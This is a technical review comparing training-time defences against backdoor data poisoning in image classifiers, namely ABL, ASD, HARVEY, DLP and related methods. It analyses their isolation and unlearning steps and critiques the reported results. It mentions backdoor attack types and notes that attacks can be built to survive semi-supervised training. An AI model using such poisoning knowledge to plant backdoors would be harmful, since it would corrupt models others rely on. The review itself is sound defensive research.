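Li and colleagues give two reasons why stopping after a few epochs and deleting the samples with the lowest loss fails as a defence. First, some poisoned samples still have a high loss even when their average is low, and those left in the data can be enough for a backdoor, since attacks such as Trojan can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Second, if training continues for longer, many clean samples reach a low loss too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a 10% BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 lowest-loss samples were poisoned, compared with the roughly 10% expected from picking samples at random.

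ABL keeps the gap open with a technique called local gradient ascent. During the first 20 epochs, the network minimises

L₁ = average over all samples of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the sample's training loss and γ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. The sign is +1 when the loss is above γ and −1 when it is below. A sample with a loss of 0.8 therefore trains as usual, while a sample with a loss of 0.3 enters with a minus sign, so the next update tries to raise its loss. Clean samples end up hovering around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, for the given label.

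The same upward push acts on the poisoned samples, but their loss still falls well below the threshold. Li and colleagues attribute this to how fast the loss of these samples falls. The shrinking gradient of the cross-entropy probably helps too. Its magnitude with respect to the score of a sample's own label is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. This is about 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. A sample whose loss falls quickly past the threshold soon reaches a region where the push is too weak to bring it back, whereas one whose loss falls slowly meets the push at nearly full strength.

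With the threshold in place, all of the 500 lowest-loss samples in the same BadNets experiment were poisoned:

| Dataset | Precision without a threshold | Precision with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset (12 classes) | 21% | 100% |

Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100%, although training fluctuated more at 1.5. These figures are for BadNets only. Li and colleagues also compared ABL with two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activations. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL had the highest average precision. The other two did well on BadNets and Trojan but poorly on four attacks with more complex triggers that cover the whole image.

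The exact form of the objective doesn't seem to matter much. Flooding, a technique against overfitting that keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level, isolated poisoned samples almost as well. But label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, worked much less well. Li and colleagues suspect that it made the model similarly confident on clean and poisoned samples.

### Unlearning with one sample in a hundred

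At the end of epoch 20, ABL ranks all samples by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 of the 50,000 training samples in CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 samples are poisoned, so even with perfect precision, recall is only 10%. The other 4,500 poisoned samples would stay among the remaining 49,500, which would still have a poisoning rate of 9.1%.

Deleting the isolated samples is therefore not enough to remove the backdoor. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained the network from scratch, the attack success rate was still 100%. In another of their experiments, four of six attacks had success rates close to 100% with just 250 poisoned samples.

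A larger isolated set would catch more poisoned samples. Isolating 20% of the data, deleting it and retraining brought the attack success rate down to 11.2%, with a clean accuracy of 86.0%. But at least half of those 10,000 samples must have been clean, and a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't tell how many to remove. ABL itself has a further problem with a larger set, because it unlearns everything in the set, including the clean samples.

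The unlearning step uses a second objective:

L₂ = average ℓ over the remaining samples − average ℓ over the isolated samples

Minimising L₂ lowers the loss on the remaining samples and raises it on the isolated ones. Since the poisoned samples share a trigger and a target class, the model can raise the loss on the 500 isolated samples by breaking the link between the trigger and the class. This also changes its predictions for the 4,500 poisoned samples that ABL missed.

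The 4,500 missed samples still reinforce the backdoor during unlearning, but they have little influence because the objective averages the loss over the isolated and remaining samples separately. Each isolated sample has a weight of 1/500 and each remaining sample 1/49,500, so an isolated sample counts 99 times as much. The missed samples have a combined weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09, against 1 for the isolated set. The objective as written therefore weights unlearning the backdoor about eleven times as heavily as relearning it.

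The full schedule lasts 100 epochs on CIFAR-10:

| Epochs | Training data | Objective | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | All samples | L₁, learning rate 0.1 | Separate the losses, then isolate 1% |
| 21–80 | All samples, with random crops, flips and masking | Ordinary cross-entropy | Recover clean accuracy |
| 81–100 | Remaining and isolated samples | L₂, learning rate 0.0001 | Unlearn the trigger |

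The middle stage trains on the poisoned samples like any others, so the network has 60 epochs to learn the backdoor thoroughly. The defence then depends on the last 20 epochs, when the network unlearns it, although Li and colleagues present ABL as a way to prevent backdoors during training. However, isolation adds less than 10% to the standard training time on CIFAR-10.

### Results against ten attacks

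Li and colleagues tested ABL on ten attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and shows which attacks the network had learned almost completely after two epochs.

| Attack | Trigger | Learned in two epochs | Without defence (%) | With ABL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | Yes | 100 | 3.0 |
| Trojan | Pattern tuned to excite chosen neurons | Yes | 100 | 3.8 |
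| Blend | Random pixels mixed into the image | Yes | 100 | 16.2 |
| Dynamic | Different pattern for each image | Yes | 100 | 18.5 |
| CL | Patch and noise, correct labels | Yes | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| DFST | Change of image style | Yes | 99.8 | 5.3 |
| SIG | Faint stripes, correct labels | No | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| FC | Images tuned to resemble another class inside the network | No | 88.5 | 0.1 |
| LBA | Pattern tuned to the network's internal features | No | 99.1 | 0.1 |
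| CBA | Mixture of features from ordinary images | Not reported | 90.6 | 29.8 |

ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Neural Attention Distillation, the best of three earlier defences, reached 20.4% and needed a trusted set equal to 5% of the training data. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8% with ABL, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues used random crops and flips for the defences but not for the undefended models.

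The table doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that stronger attacks are easier to detect or disrupt, at least as a general rule. The three attacks that the network learned more slowly ended with the lowest success rates apart from CL's, while Blend and Dynamic, which it learned within two epochs, still succeeded more than 15% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate because their triggers merge with the background, but ABL almost eliminated SIG on CIFAR-10. A rapid fall in loss helps ABL find some poisoned samples, but it evidently doesn't determine how completely the model can unlearn the trigger.

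The two clean-label results may also come from a much heavier attack than most clean-label experiments use. If the 10% poisoning rate refers to the whole training set, as it does for the other attacks, it would cover every image of the target class in a dataset with ten equal classes. At a rate of 1%, SIG succeeded on 62% of triggered images without a defence and CL on 54%, and ABL reduced both rates to almost zero.

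Li and colleagues also claim that isolating 1% of the data is enough even when half of the training set is poisoned. They tested this with four attacks. The attack success rates after ABL (%) were:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 16.1 | 27.3 | 25.7 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.4 |

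The claim holds for BadNets, but with Blend and Dynamic about a quarter of triggered images are still classified as the attacker's class at 50% poisoning, which few users would accept. A possible reason is that when 25,000 samples are poisoned, the 24,500 that ABL misses have a combined weight of about 0.5 in L₂, so unlearning outweighs relearning by only two to one. Clean accuracy at that poisoning rate was also 2 to 5 points lower than without the defence.

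ABL always isolates 1% of the training samples, so if nobody has attacked the dataset, it unlearns clean samples. In Li and colleagues' tests on clean data, ABL lowered accuracy modestly, from 89.1% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and by about 1.5 points on the other two datasets.

### Unlearning only as much as necessary

*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) measured ABL's isolation step on seven attacks, mostly at a poisoning rate of 5%. The step caught 91% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. An isolated set of 1% of the training data could hold at most a fifth of the poisoned samples, so the set must have been much larger here. For BadNets, the rates imply about 2,370 poisoned and 320 clean samples in the isolated set, a precision of 88%. Local gradient ascent can therefore find most of the poisoned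 samples, but not with the perfect precision of the 1% experiment.

They also tested unlearning separately from isolation by giving two training methods the same isolated samples. With ABL's method, clean accuracy fell sharply as the attack success rate fell. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising a sample's loss long after the model has stopped assigning it to the target class, and these updates damage other predictions. Chen, Wu and Zhou applied gradient ascent only to flagged samples that the model still assigned to the given label, which kept clean accuracy high.

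Their defence, PIPD, uses ABL's losses only as a starting point. After training with local gradient ascent, it treats the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. It looks for network channels that respond much more strongly to the probably poisoned samples, adds up each sample's activations in those channels, and splits the dataset into two groups by the totals. It adds the samples in the clean group to the clean reference set and searches for channels again.

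At 20% poisoning, PIPD's first pass wrongly flagged around 30% of clean samples, and the BadNets and Blend attacks still succeeded on about 99% of triggered images. After three passes, the success rate was below 2% for all four attacks in that test. In the main comparison of isolation methods, PIPD caught 99.95% of the poisoned samples and flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. When Chen, Wu and Zhou deliberately replaced 80% of the initial suspected samples with clean ones, PIPD still caught more than 99% of the poisoned samples in all five attacks they tried. Loss may thus be more useful for finding a few likely poisoned samples than for sorting the whole dataset.

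### Learning without the suspect labels

Another way to avoid the damage from unlearning is to keep the suspect images but ignore their labels. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) introduces decoupled training, or DBD, which first trains most of the network by self-supervised learning. This uses the images without labels and places similar-looking ones close together, so an image of a dog with a trigger lies near other dogs even if the attacker has labelled it "cat".

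DBD next trains only the final layer, this time with all the given labels. An image of a dog that contains the trigger and is labelled "cat" tends to get a high loss because its internal features are those of a dog. DBD keeps the labels of the low-loss samples, removes the labels of the rest, and fine-tunes the network by semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled images. Low loss suggests a clean sample here, whereas in ABL it suggests a poisoned one. The network hasn't yet learned the trigger, so a poisoned sample tends to get a high loss, just as an ordinary mislabelled sample does.

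In its original tests on CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the success rates of BadNets, Blend, WaNet and a clean-label attack to below 2%, with clean accuracies between 91% and 93%. However, DBD is slow to train, and its final layer can learn the backdoor when trained on the poisoned labels. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the second problem as the reason DBD failed completely against Dynamic (which they call IAB) in their experiments.

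ASD addresses two weaknesses of ABL. ABL chooses its isolated set once and can't correct it later, and unlearning a set that includes clean samples lowers accuracy. ASD keeps a clean pool, whose labels it uses, and a polluted pool, whose labels it ignores, and revises both in every epoch. It needs a small trusted set to start, normally ten clean images per class.

For the first 60 epochs, ASD enlarges the clean pool by ten samples per class every five epochs, choosing those with the lowest loss. From epoch 60 to 90, the pool consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class, because a fixed quota for each class would force ASD to take many samples labelled as the target class, which contains the poisoned samples. All other samples go into the polluted pool, and the network trains on both pools by semi-supervised learning.

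By epoch 90, poisoned samples have a high loss because the network has mostly trained without their labels. But difficult clean samples have a high loss too, and leaving them out keeps accuracy down. To separate them, ASD uses the fact that triggers are easy to learn. It makes a temporary copy of the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all the given labels. For each sample it then computes

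loss reduction = loss before the epoch − loss after the epoch

A poisoned sample's loss falls from high to almost zero because the copy learns the trigger at once, while a hard clean sample's loss falls much less. For example, the loss on a dog image with the trigger and the label "cat" might fall by 7.9 in the epoch, from 8 to 0.1, while the loss on a blurred but correctly labelled cat image falls by only 2, from 8 to 6. ASD puts the samples with the smallest reductions into the clean pool, including easy clean samples, whose losses were already near zero. It then discards the copy, so training it doesn't put the backdoor in the real network.

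Gao and colleagues call this step the meta-split and repeat it until epoch 120. Without it, clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. The slow start was just as important, because when they added samples to the clean pool much faster, many poisoned samples got in and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the clean-label attack.

On CIFAR-10, ASD averaged 93.3% clean accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate, compared with 88.7% and 2.1% for ABL. The accuracy gain was largest for WaNet (93.1% against 84.1%) and Refool, which imitates reflections in glass (93.5% against 82.7%). According to Gao and colleagues, ABL's isolated set can contain clean samples under these attacks, so the network unlearns useful images. On GTSRB and an ImageNet subset, ASD was only 1.1 and 2.5 points more accurate than ABL. ASD took about three times as long to train as ABL, but less than a quarter as long as DBD.

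ASD's 100 trusted seed images are a weak point. The defence still worked when one to three of them were poisoned, but with four, the success rates of Blend and the clean-label attack rose to about 99%. Gao and colleagues found that 100 clean images from ImageNet could replace the seed images, with accuracies above 92% and attack success rates below 4%, so a defender doesn't necessarily need trusted samples from the suspect dataset.

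ASD also works better as a defence than as a detector. In Chen, Wu and Zhou's comparison, its polluted pool contained 98% of the BadNets samples but also 48% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 5%, fewer than one in ten samples in that pool would be poisoned. This does little harm when the network can still learn from the images, but the pool would be of little use to someone who wanted a short list of samples to inspect.

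### A model trained to recognise the backdoor

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, which uses ABL's idea that poisoned samples have a low loss, but aims to find nearly all of them. HARVEY trains a reference model to learn the backdoor well and little else. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that such a model is easier to obtain than one that has learned only from clean samples, because the backdoor is the easier task.

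HARVEY starts by training an ordinary network for 20 epochs on all the data and taking the half with the lowest loss as suspects. It then creates the reference model from a new random start and improves it over a series of rounds, each of which has three steps:

1. Train for ten epochs on the current suspects, using ABL's local gradient ascent with γ = 0.01 so that the model doesn't overfit the clean samples among them.
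2. Unlearn the presumed clean samples for one epoch, but only those that the model still classifies correctly.
3. Score the whole dataset again, divide it into suspect and clean samples, and use the half of the suspects with the lowest loss for the next round.

The share of poisoned samples among the suspects rises each round, which makes the reference model more specialised and the next division more accurate. In an experiment with the Blend attack, the division settled after about ten rounds.

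By then the reference model is so biased towards the target class that most clean samples of that class also have a low loss. HARVEY therefore scores the final suspects with the reference model from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary features. Suspects with a high loss under that earlier model go back to the clean set. HARVEY then deletes the remaining suspects and trains an ordinary network on the clean set for 100 epochs, with no unlearning step.

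Zhao and Wressnegger score samples with the reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with given label y works out as

RCE = C · (1 − p_y)

where C is a constant. They divide the dataset at C/2 and credit this loss with separating clean and poisoned samples better than ordinary cross-entropy. Both losses depend only on p_y, however, and both fall as it rises, so for a given model they rank the samples in exactly the same order. What differs is the scale. Reverse cross-entropy runs from 0 to C, and its midpoint always means a probability of 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy has no midpoint, but a cut-off of ln 2, or about 0.69, would divide the samples identically.

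When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy, they used a cut-off of 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%. Many clean samples then counted as suspects, and clean accuracy under the Blend attack fell from 93.4% to 87.8%. This shows that the cut-off matters, but not that reverse cross-entropy is the better score. Reverse cross-entropy is still convenient because its scale is bounded, so a defender can set the cut-off at the midpoint without knowing which samples are poisoned.

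On CIFAR-10 with a 10% WaNet attack, HARVEY caught 98.5% of the poisoned samples with a precision of 67%. It missed 73 of the 5,000 poisoned samples and discarded roughly 2,400 clean ones. The final model had an attack success rate of 1.2%, so in this case the 73 missed samples were too few for the backdoor to work. ABL's original setting would have missed at least 4,500 poisoned samples.

Discarding clean samples seems to have had little effect on accuracy, which averaged 93.6% on CIFAR-10 with HARVEY and 93.7% without a defence. But accuracy for each class would be a better test, because most of the discarded clean samples may have come from the target class. That class has only a tenth of the test images, so a loss of ten points on it would lower overall accuracy by just one point.

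Zhao and Wressnegger also tested HARVEY and ABL on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. The average attack success rate was 0.1% with HARVEY and 17% with ABL. ABL's average was entirely due to the Blend attack, which succeeded on almost every triggered image. Clean accuracy was 57% with HARVEY and 47% with ABL. HARVEY took 5.7 hours, compared with 3.5 for ABL and 3.2 for ordinary training.

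### Two comparisons on CIFAR-10

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY only with defences that need no clean reference data, so they left out ASD. Its results and HARVEY's come from separate experiments, though both used the network ResNet-18 and five of the six attacks were the same:

| Defence | Gao and colleagues: accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Zhao and Wressnegger: accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
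|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 99.4 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| ABL | 88.7 | 2.1 | 88.5 | 11.2 |
| DBD | 91.5 | 17.0 | 91.5 | 73.0 |
| ASD | 93.3 | 1.1 | – | – |
| HARVEY | – | – | 93.6 | 0.9 |

ASD and HARVEY are too close to rank on this evidence. The poisoning rates also differed. Gao and colleagues used 5% for most attacks, and Zhao and Wressnegger mostly used 10%.

The scores for the older defences vary much more. WaNet succeeded on 2% of triggered images after ABL in one set of experiments and on 56% in the other. The higher poisoning rate may explain part of this difference. But Gao and colleagues also searched for the best ABL settings for each attack, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger used the settings from the original paper. Using the original settings is closer to what a defender could do, because a defender without the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate and so cannot tell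 which settings reduce it most.

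## Entropy instead of loss: the DLP defence

Ying and Wu argue that ABL's loss ranking isn't accurate enough and that, because ABL unlearns the backdoor in the last epochs, no later training repairs the damage to clean accuracy. Their defence, DLP ("decoupled learning process"), ranks samples by predictive entropy, unlearns the backdoor early and finishes with fine-tuning.

Entropy doesn't depend on the given label, so DLP can rank the samples in a dataset even when the labels are unreliable. Ying and Wu borrow this ranking from active learning but use both ends of it, treating the easiest samples as probably poisoned and the hardest as probably clean.

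### Three stages

DLP first trains the network on the whole dataset for 10 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. By then the network has learned the backdoor almost perfectly but the real task only in part, so it tends to be confident about triggered images and unsure about many clean ones. DLP then computes the entropy of every sample and selects two sets. The first is the 1% of the dataset with the lowest entropy. The second is the 1% of each class with the highest entropy, so it is varied and includes every class. On CIFAR-10, each set contains about 500 samples.

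In the second stage, DLP applies gradient ascent to the low-entropy set for 20 epochs, raising the loss on samples that are probably poisoned. With 500 samples and a batch size of 128, this takes about 80 weight updates. DLP's objective lacks the term that ABL uses to keep the loss low on the remaining samples, so clean accuracy can fall substantially.

The third stage repairs the network by semi-supervised learning. DLP keeps the labels of the high-entropy set and deletes all the others, including those of the samples it has just unlearned. It then trains on everything with an existing algorithm called FixMatch. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how FixMatch uses an unlabelled image:

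1. It alters the image slightly, for example by flipping or cropping it, and lets the network predict its class.
2. If the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, the predicted class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise the image has no effect on that update.
3. It alters the original image much more strongly and trains the network to predict the pseudo-label for this version too.

The labelled images enter the training loss through ordinary cross-entropy.

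### Results by stage

Ying and Wu tested DLP on CIFAR-10 against five attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. They used WideResNet-16-1, the small network from the ABL experiments. All values are percentages.

| Attack | Clean accuracy after stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Attack success after stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75.5 | 61.2 | 93.1 | 99.96 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
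| Trojan | 77.9 | 65.1 | 92.2 | 99.78 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Blend | 71.8 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 99.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| CL | 74.4 | 71.0 | 92.0 | 99.86 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| SIG | 69.0 | 52.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second stage removes the backdoor, and the third raises the average clean accuracy from 59% to 92%. In the second stage, clean accuracy fell by almost 15 points on average and by 26 for Blend, although Ying and Wu write that unlearning affects it only slightly. Forgetting the target class completely would lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a test set with ten equally sized classes, so under Blend the network must also have become less accurate on other classes. Ying and Wu suspect that Blend and SIG images resemble mixtures of two pictures, so the network can't unlearn the trigger without also unlearning ordinary image features.

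On a subset of ImageNet, the final clean accuracy was about 93% for all four attacks tested, and attack success rates were below 0.3%. Five other network architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10. When the training data contained no poison, DLP still unlearned 1% of the samples, but the fine-tuning limited the drop in accuracy to 0.3 percentage points, from 93.3% to 93.0%.

An attack success rate of exactly zero is lower than expected from a model that ignores the trigger. A classifier with 93% accuracy gets 7% of images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of the images from other classes would be assigned to the target class. A rate of zero may mean that the trigger still has an effect, now making the model less likely to predict the target class. Below about 1%, differences between defences are weak evidence of which one removes a backdoor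 better.

### Why the fine-tuning does not restore the backdoor

Most of the poisoned samples are still in the dataset during the third stage. The low-entropy set can hold at most 500 of the 5,000, and DLP doesn't discard even those. Ying and Wu give two reasons why the network still doesn't learn the backdoor. The poisoned samples no longer have labels, so the network can't learn to associate the trigger with the target class, and the strong alterations in FixMatch tend to destroy the trigger.

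The first reason holds only if the network has already forgotten the backdoor. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to a picture of a dog and labelled it "cat". After successful unlearning, the network predicts "dog", and FixMatch trains it to keep predicting "dog" when the trigger is present. If the backdoor were still there, the network would predict "cat" with high confidence, and FixMatch would in effect restore the attacker's label by using that prediction as the pseudo-label. This explains why the attack success rate hardly fell when Ying and Wu skipped the unlearning. Deleting labels and altering images can keep a backdoor from returning, but they didn't remove the existing backdoor in that test.

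Semi-supervised learning can slightly strengthen a weak backdoor that remains after partial cleaning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, tested another defence that filters by entropy and then uses semi-supervised learning. When they applied a standard form of semi-supervised learning to a partly cleaned network, the success rate of BadNets rose from 0.4% to 1.2% and that of CL from 2.1% to 3.3%. They attribute this to poisoned images that the network relabelled as the target class. For WaNet, the same step lowered the rate from 25% to 1%, because the network gave most of the poisoned images their true class.

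Ying and Wu define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set. If their 10% rate also applied to the clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, then every target-class image carried the trigger, including the 50 or so whose labels DLP kept. Neither of their two reasons applies to those images, because they have labels and FixMatch doesn't alter them strongly. Perhaps the two attacks poisoned fewer images, or perhaps 50 were too few to rebuild the backdoor.

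An attacker who expects semi-supervised training can design an attack for it. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) found that older backdoor attacks failed when only the unlabelled images were poisoned, but an attack designed for semi-supervised training usually succeeded on more than 80% of triggered images. Connor and Emanuele also planted backdoors in FixMatch by poisoning only unlabelled images. DLP's last stage is safe against the five attacks in its experiments, but it may not be safe against others.

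### Entropy against loss

Ying and Wu compared their entropy filter with three others. One ranks samples by training loss. The other two, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for unusual patterns in the network's activations. Entropy identified the samples most accurately under every attack, and training loss came second. The activation-based methods did much worse on complex triggers.

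The most important evidence for choosing between loss and entropy is a single chart. Ying and Wu don't specify whether the loss filter included ABL's local gradient ascent, which made a large difference to precision in Li and colleagues' BadNets experiment. If it didn't, the comparison is only weak evidence about ABL's filter.

Ying and Wu's explanation is that entropy uses the probabilities of all classes, whereas the loss uses only one. The formulas do differ in this way, but the difference can hardly matter at the low end of the ranking, where DLP looks for poison. Suppose the network gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.99. The entropy is 0.056 if the remaining 0.01 all goes to a second class, and 0.078 if it is spread evenly over the other nine. Lowering the largest probability from 0.99 to 0.985 changes the entropy by about as much. Among samples this confident, the ranking therefore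 depends almost entirely on the largest probability. For a poisoned sample the network has learned, that is the probability of the given label, which also determines the loss.

Loss and entropy differ more when the network confidently predicts a class other than the given label. The loss filter does not flag such a sample, while the entropy filter may flag it as poisoned. The sample is more likely to be mislabelled or an ordinary error of the network, since a learned trigger makes the network agree with the attacker's label. Entropy should therefore be less precise than loss in this case. If entropy does find poisoned samples much better than loss, the cause is probably how Ying and Wu trained the network or computed the loss, not the extra probabilities that entropy uses.

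The probabilities of the other classes matter more at high entropy, where DLP looks for clean samples. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* reports a relevant test using the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, with scores summed over many epochs because single-epoch scores were unstable. When Zhao and Wressnegger kept the 40% of samples with the greatest uncertainty, entropy and margin both excluded nearly all the poisoned ones, while least confidence let many through. Least confidence uses only the largest probability, so adding a second evidently helped. But margin uses only the two largest and did almost as well as entropy, so a filter doesn't need all ten probabilities.

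Zhu and colleagues also consider entropy a better guide than the loss, which they say is too similar for clean and poisoned samples. However, they don't test the two filters side by side. Their defence, V&B, trains one network mainly on low-entropy samples so that it specialises in the backdoor. A second network then learns from the samples the first is uncertain about.

Their experiments do show how much an entropy filter achieves alone. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rates (%) were:

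| Defence | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Entropy filter only | 10.0 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 2.7 |
| Filter and image mixing | 0.4 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 50.0 | 2.1 |
| Complete V&B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Image mixing blends the part of each picture that most influences the network with the same area of another picture, which often breaks up the trigger. Without this mixing, the filter missed enough poisoned samples for three of the five attacks to succeed most of the time. The complete defence works well mostly because its later steps compensate for the poisoned samples the filter misses.

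### What the gain over ABL consists of

In Ying and Wu's main comparison on CIFAR-10, DLP had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average attack success rate:

| Defence | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 99.9 |
| ABL | 88.0 | 5.0 |
| ANP | 91.1 | 1.4 |
| DLP | 92.4 | 0.2 |

ANP, which prunes neurons from a model that already has a backdoor, was the closest competitor. It kept the attack success rate below 1% for four of the five attacks, so its difference from DLP there was negligible. The rate reached 4% for the fifth attack, CL. Unlike DLP, however, ANP needs some trusted images.

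DLP differs from ABL in its filter, the order of its steps and its use of semi-supervised learning, and the averages can't show how much each contributes. Most of the 4-point gain in clean accuracy could come from FixMatch. Connor and Emanuele cite 94.9% accuracy for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, although with a larger network. With about 500 mostly clean labels, a final accuracy of 93% may not require a particularly good choice of samples. Ying and Wu tested DLP without its second or third stage and with the two reversed. They didn't test it with a loss filter in place of the entropy filter, or with the labelled samples chosen at random.

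The training settings may also favour DLP. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the same type of network, trained ordinarily, was about 4 percentage points more accurate in Ying and Wu's experiments than in Li and colleagues', but ABL's accuracy was almost the same in both. A better training recipe apparently improved ordinary training but not ABL.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* introduced DBD in 2022 as the first backdoor defence to use semi-supervised learning. DBD keeps the labels of samples with low loss. Ying and Wu cite it but leave it out of their experiments, though a comparison would have helped.

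The defence is much weaker when the filtered sets are very small. With a filtering rate of 0.1%, or 50 samples, the attack success rate was 34% at 10% poisoning and 79% at 50% poisoning. With the standard 1%, it was 0.2% and 3.7%, and a filtering rate of 10% gave similar results. Ying and Wu didn't test poisoning rates below 10%, though they argue that attackers will avoid high rates because these make a backdoor easier to notice. Networks tend to learn a backdoor more slowly at lower poisoning rates, so ten epochs may be too few for the entropy filter.

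All five attacks date from 2019 or earlier, and the tests of V&B in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* suggest that results on older attacks may not carry over to newer ones. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, V&B held the success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet to about 1%, but a low-frequency attack succeeded on 57% of triggered images and Adaptive-Blend on 96%. DLP wasn't in that comparison. It also relies on low entropy to recognise poisoned samples, so it could fail in the same way, although its unlearning stage might help.

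Ying and Wu name multi-target attacks as DLP's main limitation, because the network doesn't learn them noticeably faster than the real task. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger turns each class into the next one, so the network must recognise both the trigger and the object to predict the attacker's label. This removes the shortcut that normally makes poisoned samples easy to learn. Entropy can still help when it is summed over many epochs and combined with an unlearning step, which held an all-to-all version of Blend to 1.9% in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests.

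### Active learning without an oracle

Ying and Wu describe active learning as a process in which experts label difficult samples, but DLP uses the labels the samples already have and selects only once, after epoch 10. It takes its acquisition function from active learning. Zhao and Wressnegger select samples by the same kind of score and call the procedure coreset selection, which is a more accurate name when no new labels are added. Ying and Wu also call the loss filter in their comparison "the classical active learning method", but computing a sample's loss requires a label, which an active learner doesn't yet have.

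Because DLP has no oracle, nobody checks the labels of the images it selects. High entropy indicates that the network hasn't associated an image with a trigger, but it doesn't show that the label is right. People make more mistakes on unclear images, and a network is often uncertain about the same ones, so in a dataset with ordinary labelling errors, DLP could keep an unusually large share of wrong labels in the small set that the final model depends on. The experiments don't test this, because CIFAR-10 has few such errors. A person could check 500 images in a few hours and would probably notice a dog labelled "cat", but not a clean-label poisoned image.

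## Loss and uncertainty compared on one benchmark: Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

A single chart is weak evidence for preferring entropy to loss, but *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* provides more. Zhao and Wressnegger tested six scores on the same poisoned dataset, used the best one to build a defence called ABCS, and compared ABCS with five older defences on eight attacks.

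A coreset is a subset of the training set chosen to train a model nearly as well as the whole. Researchers developed coreset selection to save computing time. Many methods keep the samples from which the network can still learn the most. Once a network has learned a trigger, it classifies every image containing it with high confidence, so these methods tend to leave such images out, even without any information about the attack. Other methods try to cover every region of the data, so they select more poisoned samples.

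A coreset must be almost free of poison, but it doesn't have to contain every clean sample. Selecting one is therefore easier than sorting the whole dataset, which is the aim of HARVEY and ASD. In the conference slides, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a less precise split is also more robust.

### Three scores that use the given label

Entropy, margin and least confidence are computed without the label. Zhao and Wressnegger compared them with forgetting, GraNd and EL2N, three scores that require the label and that they call loss-based.

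Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) introduced forgetting, a count of how often a network starts to misclassify a sample it had classified correctly, in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. They found that networks forget some samples often and others never, and that different architectures forget the same ones. Using these counts, they could leave out a large share of the data without hurting accuracy.

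Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted scores that work after only a few epochs. GraNd, short for gradient norm, is

GraNd(x, y) = E ‖∇ loss(x, y)‖

Here ∇ loss is the gradient of the sample's training loss with respect to the network's weights, ‖·‖ is its length, and E is an average over networks trained from different random starts. Paul and colleagues prove that if a sample is removed from a training step, the rate at which the loss on any other sample falls changes by at most a constant times the length of the removed sample's gradient. A sample with a small gradient therefore has little influence at that point in training.

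EL2N, the length of the error vector, is a cheaper approximation:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p − e_y‖

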